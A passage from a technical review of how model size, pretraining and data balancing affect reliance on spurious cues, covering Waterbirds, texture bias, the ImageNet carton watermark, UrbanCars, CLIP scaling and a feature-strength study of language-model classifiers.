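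With a suitable balancing method, larger models were generally more accurate on the worst group. The gain reached 12 percentage points among models that fitted every training example and 40 points among those that did not. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable method, increasing model size either made no difference or lowered worst-group accuracy. The clearest drop was on CivilComments, where the task is to detect toxic comments and the shortcut is any mention of an identity such as a religion. Average accuracy rose with size in every case, even when worst-group accuracy fell.

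The best way to balance the classes depends on whether the rare group belongs to the larger or smaller class. Waterbirds has about 3.3 landbirds for every waterbird. Discarding landbirds until the classes are equal would cut the number of landbirds on water from 184 to about 56, and worst-group accuracy falls. On CelebA, the rare group is blond men, who belong to the smaller class, so discarding images of people with other hair colours doesn't remove any blond men. Showing the smaller class more often avoids discarding data, but on CelebA and CivilComments it eventually led models to overfit the few repeated examples.

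LaBonte and colleagues also repeated Pham and colleagues' ResNet comparison with balanced classes. Larger networks improved much more on Waterbirds than they had before. On CelebA, balancing raised accuracy at every size but the trend stayed flat, whereas a newer family of networks did improve with size. The null result on CelebA is therefore not a fixed property of the dataset. (The paper attributes the 2020 finding to ordinary training on unbalanced classes, but the harm from size appeared when rare groups had extra weight.)

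### How much pretraining, and on what

In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?* (2023), Ghosal and Li found that pretraining on more images can change the effect of model size. They fine-tuned several families of image models on Waterbirds with ordinary training. ViT and Swin are vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and learn which to combine. BiT is a family of ResNets. The table gives worst-group accuracy for three sizes of each family.

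| Family and parameters (millions) | Pretraining images | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT (5.6, 21.8, 86.1) | 12.8 million | 71.7% | 85.5% | 89.3% |
| ViT | None | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| Swin (27.5, 48.8, 86.7) | 12.8 million | 78.5% | 83.2% | 87.5% |
| Swin | 1.3 million | 50.7% | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| BiT (23.5, 42.5, 211) | 12.8 million | 75.1% | 77.5% | 80.5% |
| BiT | 1.3 million | 63.5% | 64.9% | 60.3% |
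| BiT | None | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.09% |

After pretraining on 12.8 million images, every model family improved steadily with size. After pretraining on 1.3 million, the largest Swin and BiT models did slightly worse than the mid-sized ones. Without pretraining, all the models fitted the training set perfectly and failed almost completely on the worst group.

The gap between average and worst-group accuracy also narrowed, from 17.9 points in the smallest pretrained ViT to 7.5 in the largest, which suggests that the higher worst-group accuracy didn't come only from recognising birds better in general. Ghosal and Li tested reliance on the background more directly by pasting each bird onto both kinds of background. When the largest ViT classified a bird correctly on one background, it gave the same answer on the other background 93.9% of the time.

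The pretrained features alone were not sufficient. When Ghosal and Li froze them and trained only a final linear classifier on the usual Waterbirds images, worst-group accuracy was 68.3% for the largest ViT and 0.1% for the smallest. They conclude that the larger models do better because they generalise better from the exceptions during fine-tuning.

*Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) argues that pretraining generally does not correct biases in the fine-tuning data. The paper proves that, in a simple linear classifier, pretraining affects only the directions in which the fine-tuning inputs do not vary. Pretraining can help with photographs taken at night when all the fine-tuning photographs were taken in daytime, but it cannot help when a familiar bird appears against a familiar background that it is rarely paired with. In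 one experiment, the researchers tinted photographs so that the colour correlated with the label. Pretrained models were hardly more robust to a change in the tints than models trained from scratch that had the same accuracy before the change.

The results conflict with Ghosal and Li's partly because the two papers measure robustness differently. Cohen-Wang and colleagues count only robustness beyond what a model's ordinary accuracy predicts, whereas worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds includes any general improvement in recognising birds. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also assume in their theorem that the classifier cannot fit every label perfectly, but the Waterbirds networks could. Pretraining may help on Waterbirds mainly because 4,795 images are too few to learn about birds from scratch, so the benefit could be much smaller on a large fine-tuning dataset.

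Newer models can still gain a lot from size, but other choices can matter more. On Waterbirds, *A²* (2026) reports worst-group accuracies of 78.7% for a 21-million-parameter version of DINOv2, a vision transformer pretrained without labels, and 94.9% for a version with 1.1 billion parameters. Both were given only the centre of each picture, where the birds tend to be. With random crops instead, the smaller version scored 32.4%, so the choice of crop made a larger difference than a fiftyfold increase in size.

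### What a pilot would have predicted

Suppose a developer plans to fine-tune the largest pretrained ViT in Ghosal and Li's table and, as a pilot, trains the middle-sized ViT from scratch on the same bird images. The pilot would score 0.02% on its worst group, while the full run would score 89.3%. The developer would be right to suspect that the model relies on the background, but would greatly overestimate the damage. Training the other two sizes from scratch as well would not help, because all three score close to zero, with no useful trend. A pretrained pilot of the middle size would score 85.5%, within four points of the full run.

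The pilot's pretraining data also has to match. In the Swin results, going from the middle size to the largest appears to bring no benefit with 1.3 million pretraining images, but adds 4.3 points with 12.8 million. A pilot based on an older model can also mislead. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) finds much higher worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI for DeBERTa-v3 than for the older BERT, and attributes the difference to general improvements since BERT.

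Shrinking the training set can distort a pilot experiment more than shrinking the model. Ghosal and Li fine-tuned DeiT-III, another pretrained vision transformer, on all of Waterbirds and on a tenth of it with the same mix of groups. With all the data, the 86-million-parameter version had 82.5% accuracy on its worst group, and a version a quarter of that size had 76.2%. With a tenth of the data, the larger version had 60.6%, because its training set had only five waterbirds on land.

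A pilot can also mislead in the other direction, by making a fix look more effective than it will be in the full run. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, reweighting looked effective in small models but lost most of its benefit in models that fitted every training image. The developer could detect this risk by checking the pilot's error on the rare groups in its own training set. If the pilot still misclassifies some of those images and the full run will fit them all, the pilot's result is a poor guide to how well reweighting will work. The risk is lower for discarding data to equalise group sizes, which worked better as models grew.

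A developer who knows what a shortcut is and can act on that knowledge may not need an accurate forecast of how much a model will rely on it. On Waterbirds, Pham and colleagues got a worst-group accuracy of 39.5% with ordinary training, while the published figure for the method that focuses on whichever group has the highest error was 84.6%. The two numbers come from different experiments, but the difference is much larger than any gain Pham and colleagues got from enlarging the model. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning a pretrained model on 64 photographs, chosen so that gender did not predict hair colour, made it more robust than fine-tuning on all of CelebA.

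## Which image shortcuts fade in large vision models, and which remain?

In Waterbirds and similar datasets, researchers chose the shortcut or knew about it in advance. Networks trained on ordinary photographs also pick up cues that nobody planted, and texture is the most studied of these. An elephant's wrinkled skin identifies it almost as well as its outline does, so a network can learn to recognise elephants by either. People recognise objects mainly by shape, so this research usually treats shape as the core feature and texture as the shortcut.

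### The cue-conflict test

Robert Geirhos and others published the standard test in 2019. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to combine the shape of one object with the texture of a second, such as a bear with the texture of clocks. The set has 1,280 images from 16 everyday categories. Dropping the 80 images whose shape and texture belong to the same category leaves 1,200 conflict cases.

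The score, known as shape bias, is

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Suppose a network labels 300 images by their shape, 700 by their texture and 200 as something else. Its shape bias is 300/1,000, or 30%, because the measure excludes the 200 images where the label matched neither.

*Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) reports a shape bias of 96% for people and 22% for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. One large version of CLIP, a family of models that learn to match pictures with captions, scored about 60%. Chat models that answer questions about pictures, many of them built on CLIP, scored between 52.9% and 73.8%. In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues, 2023), ViT-22B reached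 87%, a record at the time, when most vision models scored between 20% and 30%. Gavrikov and colleagues report that image generators used as classifiers have since matched the human level.

These scores do not show that size caused the improvement. ViT-22B has about 860 times as many parameters as a ResNet-50, but it also has a different architecture and learned from about 4 billion images before its final training on ImageNet. Gavrikov and colleagues cite earlier findings that vision transformers have a higher shape bias than convolutional networks by default, and that training with captions raises it further. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports a marked shift from texture to shape when language guides the training of an image network on a reduced version of ImageNet.

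The chat models allow a cleaner comparison because several share one CLIP image encoder and differ in the size of the language model attached to it. In the LLaVA v1.5 series, shape bias rose with language model size, from 1.5 points above the encoder's own at 7 billion parameters to 4.2 points above at 13 billion. In the LLaVA-NeXT series, it fell as the language model got larger, from 0.2 points below the encoder's own at 7 billion to 2.7 below at 13 billion and 3.9 below at 34 billion.

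The prompt's wording mattered more. Gavrikov and colleagues moved one chat model's shape bias between 49% and 72% by changing only the prompt, with little effect on its accuracy. The image encoder evidently represents both shape and texture, and the language model then bases its answer on one of them, usually with near-total confidence. Comparing a pilot with a full run on this test therefore requires using the same prompt for both models.

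### How the score can rise without better use of shape

Shape bias is a ratio, so it also rises when a network gets worse at recognising texture. Beyer, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *FlexiViT*, trained a vision transformer that can divide a picture into small or large patches using the same weights. Its shape bias rose with larger patches, mainly because it named the texture less often. Larger patches also require much less compute, so a developer who used them to save money on a pilot could mistake the model's weaker recognition of texture for a more human-like reliance on shape.

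Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, note that a model naming 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has the same shape bias as one naming 80% and 20%. They found a practical example in quantisation, which shrinks a model by storing its weights with fewer bits. As they reduced the weights from 32 bits to 2, the models' preference for shape grew on the cue-conflict test while their accuracy on ordinary photographs fell. Measuring the two cues separately showed that the models were getting worse at both.

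Another problem is that the test pictures are hard to classify. When convolutional networks could choose from all 1,000 ImageNet classes, they named the shape in only 4% of the pictures and the texture in 21%, so about three-quarters of their answers matched neither. People struggled too, and they agreed with one another much less about the textures than about the shapes.

Style transfer also spreads the texture over the whole picture, while the shape occupies only part of it. Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, removed the texture from the background only, and the same networks showed more shape bias. This fits the earlier result with coloured circles and squares, in which a network relied more on whichever shape covered more pixels. Part of the apparent preference for texture therefore comes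 from test images in which texture covers a larger area than shape.

### Removing one cue at a time

An alternative is to weaken one cue and measure how much accuracy a network loses. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) did this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, using 800 photographs, 50 from each of 16 categories. They suppressed texture by smoothing fine detail while keeping edges sharp. They suppressed local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel, by cutting each picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffling the pieces. The table shows how much accuracy 20 human participants and several networks kept, relative to their accuracy on the original images.

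| | Parameters (millions) | Texture suppressed | Local shape suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | – | 97.9% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 25.6 | 79.5% | 27.6% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 25.6 | 86.7% | 61.8% |
| EfficientNet | 30.0 | 89.2% | 24.0% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 28.6 | 92.5% | 64.7% |
| ViT | 86.6 | 92.1% | 63.6% |
| CLIP ViT | 86.6 | 94.9% | 75.8% |

The ResNet-50 with basic training, the kind of network best known for texture bias, kept most of its accuracy when texture was removed, but its accuracy collapsed without local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on small pieces of outline. A cue-conflict test could fail to detect this because style transfer copies some of those pieces along with the texture.

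Model size explains little of the variation in the table. The two ResNet-50s have the same architecture but differ by 34 points in the last column, and EfficientNet and ConvNeXtV2 differ by 41 points with almost the same number of parameters. Training with captions may explain why the CLIP model beat a plain ViT of the same size by 12 points. But some of these gains could come from practice with similar distortions, since modern training often blanks out patches of a picture, which resembles the shuffling in the test.

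The features a model relies on also depend on the kind of images it is trained on. Burgert and colleagues found that ResNet-50s depended more on colour when trained on medical images, and more on texture when trained on aerial and satellite images. Texture may be the right cue for some aerial and satellite images, such as those of crop fields. A pilot model trained on everyday photographs would be a poor guide to which features models use in either domain.

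Kim and colleagues replaced the cue-conflict test with one that uses clean pictures of shapes and textures. They scored each cue by how high its correct label came in the network's full ranking of answers. An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 showed almost no preference, with a texture share of 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the old test. Six models pretrained on much larger datasets all preferred shape, but the more accurate ones among them tended to be more sensitive to both cues. This suggests that strong models keep using texture and get better at using shape. However, the shapes came from ten classes and the textures from ten others, so the measured balance between cues also depends on which classes are easier.

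### Do larger models make human mistakes?

Two observers can use the same cue and still fail on different pictures. Error consistency measures how far their mistakes coincide, after allowing for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Agreement means that both are right or both are wrong. If a person and a network are each right on 80% of images, they would agree on 68% by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they actually agree on 84%, κ is 0.5. A κ of 0 means they agree only as often as expected by chance, and a κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same images.

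Dehghani and colleagues found that the version of ViT-22B fine-tuned on images 384 pixels wide had the highest shape bias of any vision model at the time, while the version fine-tuned at 560 pixels had the most human-like errors of any. A higher shape bias therefore doesn't always come with more human-like errors, even between versions of one model.

The causes of this improvement are also uncertain, because ViT-22B differs from older models in both data and size. Burgert and colleagues cite Lukas Muttenthaler and others (2023), who argue that how a model is trained matters more than its scale in bringing its concepts close to human ones.

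### The watermark on the cartons

Other cues have persisted through every increase in model size so far. One is a watermark on many of the training photographs in ImageNet's "carton" (cardboard box) class. It gives the name of a carton factory, or of someone to contact there, in Chinese characters. None of the carton photographs in ImageNet's standard test set has this watermark, and a ResNet-50 gets only 48% of them right, compared with 76% across all classes.

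*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test called ImageNet-W, which lays a transparent watermark over every picture in the standard test set. If a network uses the watermark as a sign of cartons, its accuracy should rise on cartons and fall on everything else. The table shows both changes in percentage points. B, L and H stand for the base, large and huge sizes of vision transformer, and MAE is a pretraining method in which the network fills in hidden parts of pictures.

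| Model | Training images | All classes | Cartons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | −26.7 | +40 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet | −6.7 | +26 |
| ViT-L | ImageNet | −6.1 | +34 |
| MAE ViT-B | ImageNet | −4.6 | +24 |
| MAE ViT-L | ImageNet | −4.4 | +22 |
| MAE ViT-H | ImageNet | −3.5 | +30 |
| CLIP ViT-L | 400 million with captions | −4.9 | +12 |
| CLIP ViT-H | 2 billion with captions | −3.6 | +16 |

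Larger models lose less accuracy across all classes, but their gain on cartons does not shrink. Small differences in the last column mean little because the test set has only 50 cartons, so each one changes accuracy by two percentage points. Still, every model classified at least six more cartons correctly, and within each family the largest version gained more than the smallest.

The two columns measure different kinds of reliance. Adding the watermark raised the average probability that the ResNet-50 gave to "carton" by 7.6 points across all pictures, and the model labelled a goldfish as a carton. For the two CLIP models in the table, the rise was only 0.03 points. They do not mistake a goldfish for a carton, but the watermark can still change their label when the picture already shows a carton.

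CLIP never trained on ImageNet's labels, but the web images used to train these two models also include watermarked cartons. A small model would have been a useful pilot here, because a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet uses the same watermark cue as models trained on billions of images, although testing it would overestimate the harm to those models. This works only because watermarks happen to appear with cartons in both datasets.

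### Suppressing one shortcut can strengthen another

Removing a shortcut that a pilot has revealed can make a model rely more on another. Li, Evtimov and colleagues showed this with UrbanCars, a dataset they assembled from cut-out pictures. Each image shows a car in front of a background, with another object beside it. The model has to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In training, the background matches the type of car 95% of the time, and so does the object, which might be a fire hydrant or a cow. Both cues are misleading at once in only 0.25% of the images.

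A ResNet-50 with ordinary training was 97.6% accurate on images with the usual mixture. Accuracy fell by 15.3 points when only the background was misleading, 11.2 points when only the object was, and 69.2 points when both were. Either cue could partly make up for the absence of the other, so a test that changed one at a time would have badly understated the problem.

The researchers then applied the method that trains on whichever group has the highest error, first with labels for only one shortcut at a time. With background labels, the accuracy lost to a misleading background fell from 14.6 points to 4.2, but the accuracy lost to a misleading object rose from 11.3 points to 26.9. With object labels, the loss from a misleading object almost vanished, but the loss from a misleading background more than doubled to 31.4 points. Labels for both shortcuts reduced both losses. Gradient starvation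 may explain the increases. Once training penalises one easy cue, the other would become the quickest way to reduce the error, because the car itself is harder to learn.

Large pretrained models showed a similar trade-off. SWAG, a vision transformer pretrained on 3.6 billion images, lost about 20 points of accuracy on paintings and other artistic versions of objects, which lack the usual textures, while an ImageNet-trained model of the same size lost about 50. But when the researchers trained only a final linear classifier on SWAG's features, the accuracy lost to swapped backgrounds rose from 5.4 points to 10.4. Fine-tuning the whole network reduced that loss to 4.4, so the greater reliance on backgrounds came partly from how the researchers adapted the model.

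Li, Evtimov and colleagues found a way to reduce several shortcuts together. For each shortcut, they trained a separate final layer on pictures in which they had altered that cue. They then trained another classifier to decide how much weight to give each layer. On UrbanCars, the loss in accuracy when both cues were misleading fell from 69.2 points to 5.9. On ImageNet-W, the method cut the gain on cartons from 24 points to 6 for a base-sized MAE model and from 22 to 12 for a large one. The method works only for shortcuts that are already known, and the purpose of a pilot would be to find them.

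### One hundred and ninety-four image-text models

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on size. It tested 194 public CLIP-type models, with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters and training sets of 13 million to 12.8 billion captioned images. None of the models were trained on the test tasks. To classify a car, for example, a model compared the picture with phrases such as "a photo of a sedan car" and "a photo of a pickup car" and chose the closest match.

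The researchers measured accuracy on ImageNet and worst-group accuracy on CelebA (hair colour, with gender as the shortcut) and UrbanCars. They calculated Spearman correlations across all the models. Then they picked 11 sets in which the models differed only in the size of the image network, and compared each model with every larger one in its set.

| | ImageNet | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
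|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Correlation with amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Average change with a larger image network (points) | +2.6 | −0.6 | −4.2 |
| Comparisons in which the larger one did better / worse | 25 / 1 | 10 / 16 | 12 / 13 |

Larger models were almost always better at general object recognition. On CelebA, size made little difference in the matched sets, as with the classifiers that Pham and colleagues trained directly. On UrbanCars, the correlation with size was indistinguishable from zero.

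The average loss of 4.2 points on UrbanCars does not establish a general effect of size. The larger model did 14.9 points worse on average in the five of 11 sets that come from the SigLIP and SigLIP2 families, which share one training collection, but 1.5 points better in the other six. The 26 comparisons also reuse the same models, so they are not independent tests.

Individual results varied widely. In one family of models, worst-group accuracy was 82.4% for the smallest model, 34.4% for the next and 50.4% for the largest. In another, the larger model was 6 points better than the smaller one on images 224 pixels wide and 46 points worse at 378 pixels. A developer who had tested the smaller model at the lower resolution would have had no warning of the 46-point gap.

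Part of this variation may come from the prompts. Even a model that ignores the background can do badly on one group if the phrases fit one type of car better. For instance, UrbanCars counts vans as country cars, but the country phrases mention only trucks, jeeps and pickups. When the researchers used 80 differently worded templates instead, the correlation between size and worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars rose from 0.05 to 0.19, still far below the 0.68 for ImageNet.

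On UrbanCars, larger models tended to be more accurate, but this relationship was much weaker when a misleading object stood next to the car. The correlation between parameter count and accuracy was 0.52 when the background and the nearby object both matched the car, and 0.49 when only the background was misleading. It fell to 0.25 when only the object was misleading and to 0.16 when both were. Sarridis and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at exploiting context, which helps only when the context is right.

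### More data, or better data?

The amount of training data correlated with accuracy more consistently than the number of parameters did, with correlations between 0.50 and 0.61 across all four kinds of UrbanCars image. But much of the benefit may come from moving beyond very small datasets. Among models trained on unfiltered web images, average worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars rose from 21.2% with 13 million images to 40.7% with 128 million and 62.0% with 1 billion. With 12.8 billion images it was 60.8%, although ImageNet accuracy had risen by another 21 points.

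Sarridis and colleagues also credit careful selection of the data. Models trained on a selected collection of about 2 billion images averaged 78.7% on the worst UrbanCars group, compared with 54.1% for those trained on an unselected collection of 2.5 billion. These averages cover different models, so we can't attribute the whole gap of about 25 points to selection. A closer comparison is between models trained on filtered and unfiltered collections of 1 billion images from the same source. Both sets of models averaged 62.0% on UrbanCars, but on CelebA those trained on filtered data averaged 81.1%, compared with 52.7% for the others. Selection appears to help with some shortcuts and not others.

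Patch size also had mixed effects. In seven matched comparisons, going from 16-pixel to 32-pixel patches lowered worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars by 6.8 points on average but raised it slightly on CelebA. Larger patches also raised shape bias in the FlexiViT experiments, so a change that improves a model's score on the texture test can make it more vulnerable to a misleading scene.

### Telling the object from its usual company

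A study of CLIP's internal components gives a more favourable picture of size. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, examined four versions of CLIP with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many components, only a few of which are active for any one picture. They estimated how much each component contributed to the match between a picture and a phrase:

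contribution ≈ activation × (change in the match score per unit of activation)

This approximates how much the match score would fall if the component were switched off. For each class, the researchers recorded how much each component usually contributed on genuine examples. They then searched for pictures of other things that still matched the class name strongly, and flagged any component that contributed far more than usual, typically by more than three standard deviations.

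They inspected the flagged components by hand and found over 220 failures. Causes included words with two meanings, such as "crane", compound names, such as "Egyptian cat", writing inside the picture, and things that often appear alongside the object. They added 50 shortcuts already known from ImageNet, then measured how often a model gave a genuine example a higher match score than one of the misleading pictures. Larger versions of CLIP did consistently better, but failures remained in all of them.

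This result is compatible with the one on UrbanCars. Dreyer and colleagues tested only whether the genuine object scored higher than the distractor. Sarridis and colleagues tested whether the model chose the right label in the group where it did worst, and a poor phrase can lead to the wrong label even when the ranking is good. The larger versions were also better at telling genuine examples from unrelated pictures, so some of their advantage probably reflects generally better recognition. The four versions also differ in patch size as well as parameter count.

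Classifiers built on better features can still reproduce biases in their training labels. Dehghani and colleagues trained simple classifiers on features from vision transformers of several sizes to predict whether people in CelebA were smiling or "attractive", labels that are linked to gender in that dataset. Larger models gave higher accuracy for both women and men and a smaller accuracy gap between them. But the difference in how often the classifiers gave the label to women and to men did not shrink with model size, because accurate classifiers reproduced the pattern in the labels.

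Dreyer and colleagues found a more dangerous case in a version of CLIP adapted to skin lesions. A simple classifier trained on the model's features to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, had learned to treat a reddish background as a sign that a lesion was harmless. When the researchers made the pictures redder, the share of melanomas the classifier detected fell from 80.5% to 59.9%. They then retrained the classifier while randomly varying the component for redness, so that redness no longer predicted the diagnosis. Reddening the pictures then lowered detection by about 5 percentage points instead of 21.

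## When two features fit the data equally well, do small and large language models choose the same one?

In Waterbirds and most of the other datasets so far, the training data contained some exceptions to the shortcut. If two features both predict every training label perfectly, the data don't favour either one, and which one the model uses depends on the model and how it learns. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested which features language models of different sizes use in such cases. This was the August 2026 study that gives each feature a strength score like a chess rating.

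### Training on two cells and testing on the other two

Each contest has two features with two values each, such as language (Spanish or English) and type of text (code or prose). The model trains on two of the four possible combinations:

| | Code | Prose |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Training, label X | Test |
| English | Test | Training, label Y |

In the test examples, the two features predict different labels. A model that learned to sort by language answers X for Spanish prose and Y for English code, while one that learned to sort by type of text does the opposite.

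The study covers 37 features. Some are surface marks, such as capital letters or a single planted word, and others concern style or content, such as hedging, medical topics, harmful advice and lying. The researchers could build a full grid for 663 of the 666 possible pairs. They ran each of these pairs twice, reversing the correlation the second time (for example, Spanish code against English prose, then Spanish prose against English code), for a total of 1,326 contests.

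The AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked that each one had the intended features. Both classes drew on the same topics, so a model could not predict the label from the topic. The main contests used Qwen3-1.7B, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters.

The researchers turned this model into a classifier in two ways. One was to fine-tune all of its weights on passages, each paired with a question asking for X or Y. The other was to train a linear probe on the model's internal activity, averaged over the passage.

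### How the strength score works

To compare features A and B, the researchers averaged the classifier's log-odds in favour of A's answer over the two test cells. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds the classifier gave to one label over the other. They are measured in nats, and each additional nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. If a classifier favours the language answer by 6 nats on Spanish prose and by 4 nats on English code, the average is 5 nats in favour of language over type of text.

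Next, they looked for one number *s* per feature such that the differences came as close as possible to the measured margins:

margin of A over B ≈ *s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub>

To test the strength scores, they left out one pair of features at a time, refitted them and predicted which feature would win. The predictions were correct for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes. The results were also consistent across pairs. When feature A beat B and B beat C, A beat C 98.4% of the time with fine-tuning and 99.7% with probes.

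Leetspeak (replacing letters with digits, as in "l33t") and language were among the strongest features. Lying, harmfulness, sycophancy and references to being an AI were among the weakest. In one contest between lying and emotional tone, the researchers made every sentence of an unemotional passage false. The classifier still sorted the passage by tone, with a margin of 5.6 nats, or odds of about 270 to 1. A developer who tried to train a lie detector on data where lying and emotional tone occur together would therefore get a classifier that detects emotional writing.

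Which feature the model learned occasionally depended on how the two were paired. When the training classes were confident, happy text and hedged, sad text, the fine-tuned model learned mood, but when they were confident, sad text and hedged, happy text, it learned confidence. Assigning each feature a single strength cannot explain such reversals, and the researchers found no reliable way to predict them. A pilot therefore needs data in which the features are paired the same way as in the full run.

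The same feature also won in other kinds of training. Using an earlier list of 21 features, the researchers trained models to behave differently on the two classes, for example cheerfully on one and gloomily on the other. For well-separated pairs, the feature that controlled the behaviour was always the one that had won when models were trained to label the classes.

### From 1.7 billion parameters to 32 billion

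The researchers repeated 100 of the contests on four larger models and compared the rankings with those from Qwen3-1.7B. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B are from the same family, while Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B come from other developers and had different pretraining data. For probes, the Spearman correlation was 0.98 to 0.99 with all four models. For fine-tuning, it was 0.92 with Qwen3-8B, 0.87 with OLMo-2-7B, 0.86 with Llama-3.1-8B and 0.82 with Qwen3-32B. Using a Qwen3 model 19 times as large therefore changed the fine-tuning ranking about as much as switching to another developer's model.

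A short calculation from the study helps explain why the probe rankings transfer so well. Let **u** be the change in the model's average activity when feature A is present rather than absent, and **v** the same for feature B. The two training classes differ in both features, so their averages differ by **u** + **v**, and a simple probe scores each passage along that direction. A test passage with A but not B lies (**u** − **v**)/2 from the midpoint between the classes. Its score is therefore

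(**u** + **v**) · (**u** − **v**)/2 = (|**u**|² − |**v**|²)/2

The score is positive, and A wins, whenever A changes the average activity more than B does. Leetspeak alters words throughout a passage, while a planted word appears only once, and this difference is likely to be similar in any competent language model. The formula is exact only for a probe that assigns each passage to the class with the nearer average, but the measured probe strengths closely matched its predictions.

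Fine-tuning changes the model itself, and the researchers suspect that it can teach a model to attend to a cue that appears only once and hardly affects the average, but they could not establish this. The results of fine-tuning also vary more by chance between repeated runs.

The near-perfect agreement between probes is less useful to a developer than it looks, because the full run will usually be a fine-tuned model. Even within Qwen3-1.7B, the feature rankings from probing and fine-tuning correlate at 0.63. A better test that still takes little compute is a probe on the model's activity at the last token of the question, just before it answers. In the three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, rankings from this probe correlated with the fine-tuning ranking of Qwen3-1.7B at 0.86 to 0.89, about as well as rankings from fine-tuning those models did.

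### What a correlation of 0.82 means for a single pair

A developer usually wants to know which of two particular features will win, and a correlation across all 37 doesn't answer that directly. The following estimate is not from the study. It assumes that the strengths in the two models are jointly normal, meaning that they follow a two-dimensional bell curve. A Spearman correlation ρ then corresponds to an ordinary correlation *r*, which gives the share of pairs whose order differs between the models:

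*r* = 2 sin(πρ/6)

share of pairs that swap = arccos(*r*)/π

For Qwen3-32B, ρ = 0.82 gives *r* = 0.83, and about 19% of pairs change order between the two rankings. For Qwen3-8B, ρ = 0.92 gives *r* = 0.93, and about 12% of pairs do. If the two rankings were unrelated, half of the pairs would change order.

Swaps are much more likely between features of similar strength. The next table, from the same calculation, gives the chance of a swap for different gaps in strength between two features in the small model, measured in standard deviations of the 37 strengths.

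| Gap in the 1.7B model | Chance of a swap at 8B | Chance of a swap at 32B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 43% | 46% |
| 0.5 | 19% | 30% |
| 1 | 4% | 14% |
| 2 | Under 0.1% | 2% |

At 32 billion parameters, about 87% of the swaps would involve features less than one standard deviation apart, although only about half of all pairs are that close. A feature that wins by a wide margin in a pilot will probably also win in the larger model, but a narrow margin is little help in predicting which feature will win.

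Another of the study's checks is consistent with this. When the researchers repeated 100 contests on the same model in a chat format, the winner changed in nine, and most of those nine were near ties.

The estimate could be wrong in either direction. The strengths may not be normally distributed, since a few features, such as leetspeak, are far stronger than the rest. The researchers say the fine-tuning correlations have wide uncertainty, so the drop from 0.92 to 0.82 is not firmly established. The write-up is also inconsistent about whether the comparison between models used all 37 features or the earlier 21.

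Noise in the measurements would make the models look more different than they are. If two rankings for the same model, made with different seeds, had a correlation of only 0.90, then an observed correlation of 0.82 between the two sizes would imply an underlying correlation of about 0.91 (0.82 divided by 0.90). Fine-tuning the small model twice on the full set of contests would show how large this correction should be.

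### Features that grew stronger

The researchers repeated the contests involving safety-related features on Qwen3.6-27B, which has 27 billion parameters. With fine-tuning, all of these features were stronger than in the small model. Harmfulness gained the most, but the safety-related features as a group remained among the weakest. Because Qwen3.6 is also a newer generation of model, the gain may not come from size alone.

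A pilot with a small model could therefore raise a false alarm about a classifier for harmful advice. If the harmful examples all happened to share a stylistic quirk, the small model might learn the quirk where a larger one would learn harmfulness. For lying, which gained less from model size, the small model's failure is a better guide to how a larger model would do.

The larger model was also easier to steer. The researchers added an instruction that named the weaker feature and told the model to classify by it. In Qwen3-1.7B, the instruction usually moved the fine-tuned classifier in the right direction but worked poorly for features such as lying. In the 27-billion-parameter model, it worked well for all the safety-related features. A developer who tested this fix only on a small model might wrongly reject it.

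Another fix was to add training examples from a third cell of the grid, labelled by the weaker feature. In the small model, this made the classifier follow the weaker feature in the remaining cell for 69% of pairs, but it consistently failed when the gap in strength exceeded about 12.7 nats. When the researchers added individual counterexamples instead, the effect depended on their number, not their share of the data. A pilot that trains on a tenth of the data with the same mix would have a tenth as many counterexamples, so it would probably rely on the shortcut more than the full run would.

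People designed the study's experiments, but an automated research system ran most of them, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The main author thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but gives the overall story about an 80% chance of being right. The biggest worry is the AI-written passages, which the author only spot-checked. The broad ranking is probably reliable, since it recurred across several models and training methods. The smaller differences between model sizes are less reliable because they depend on fewer contests.

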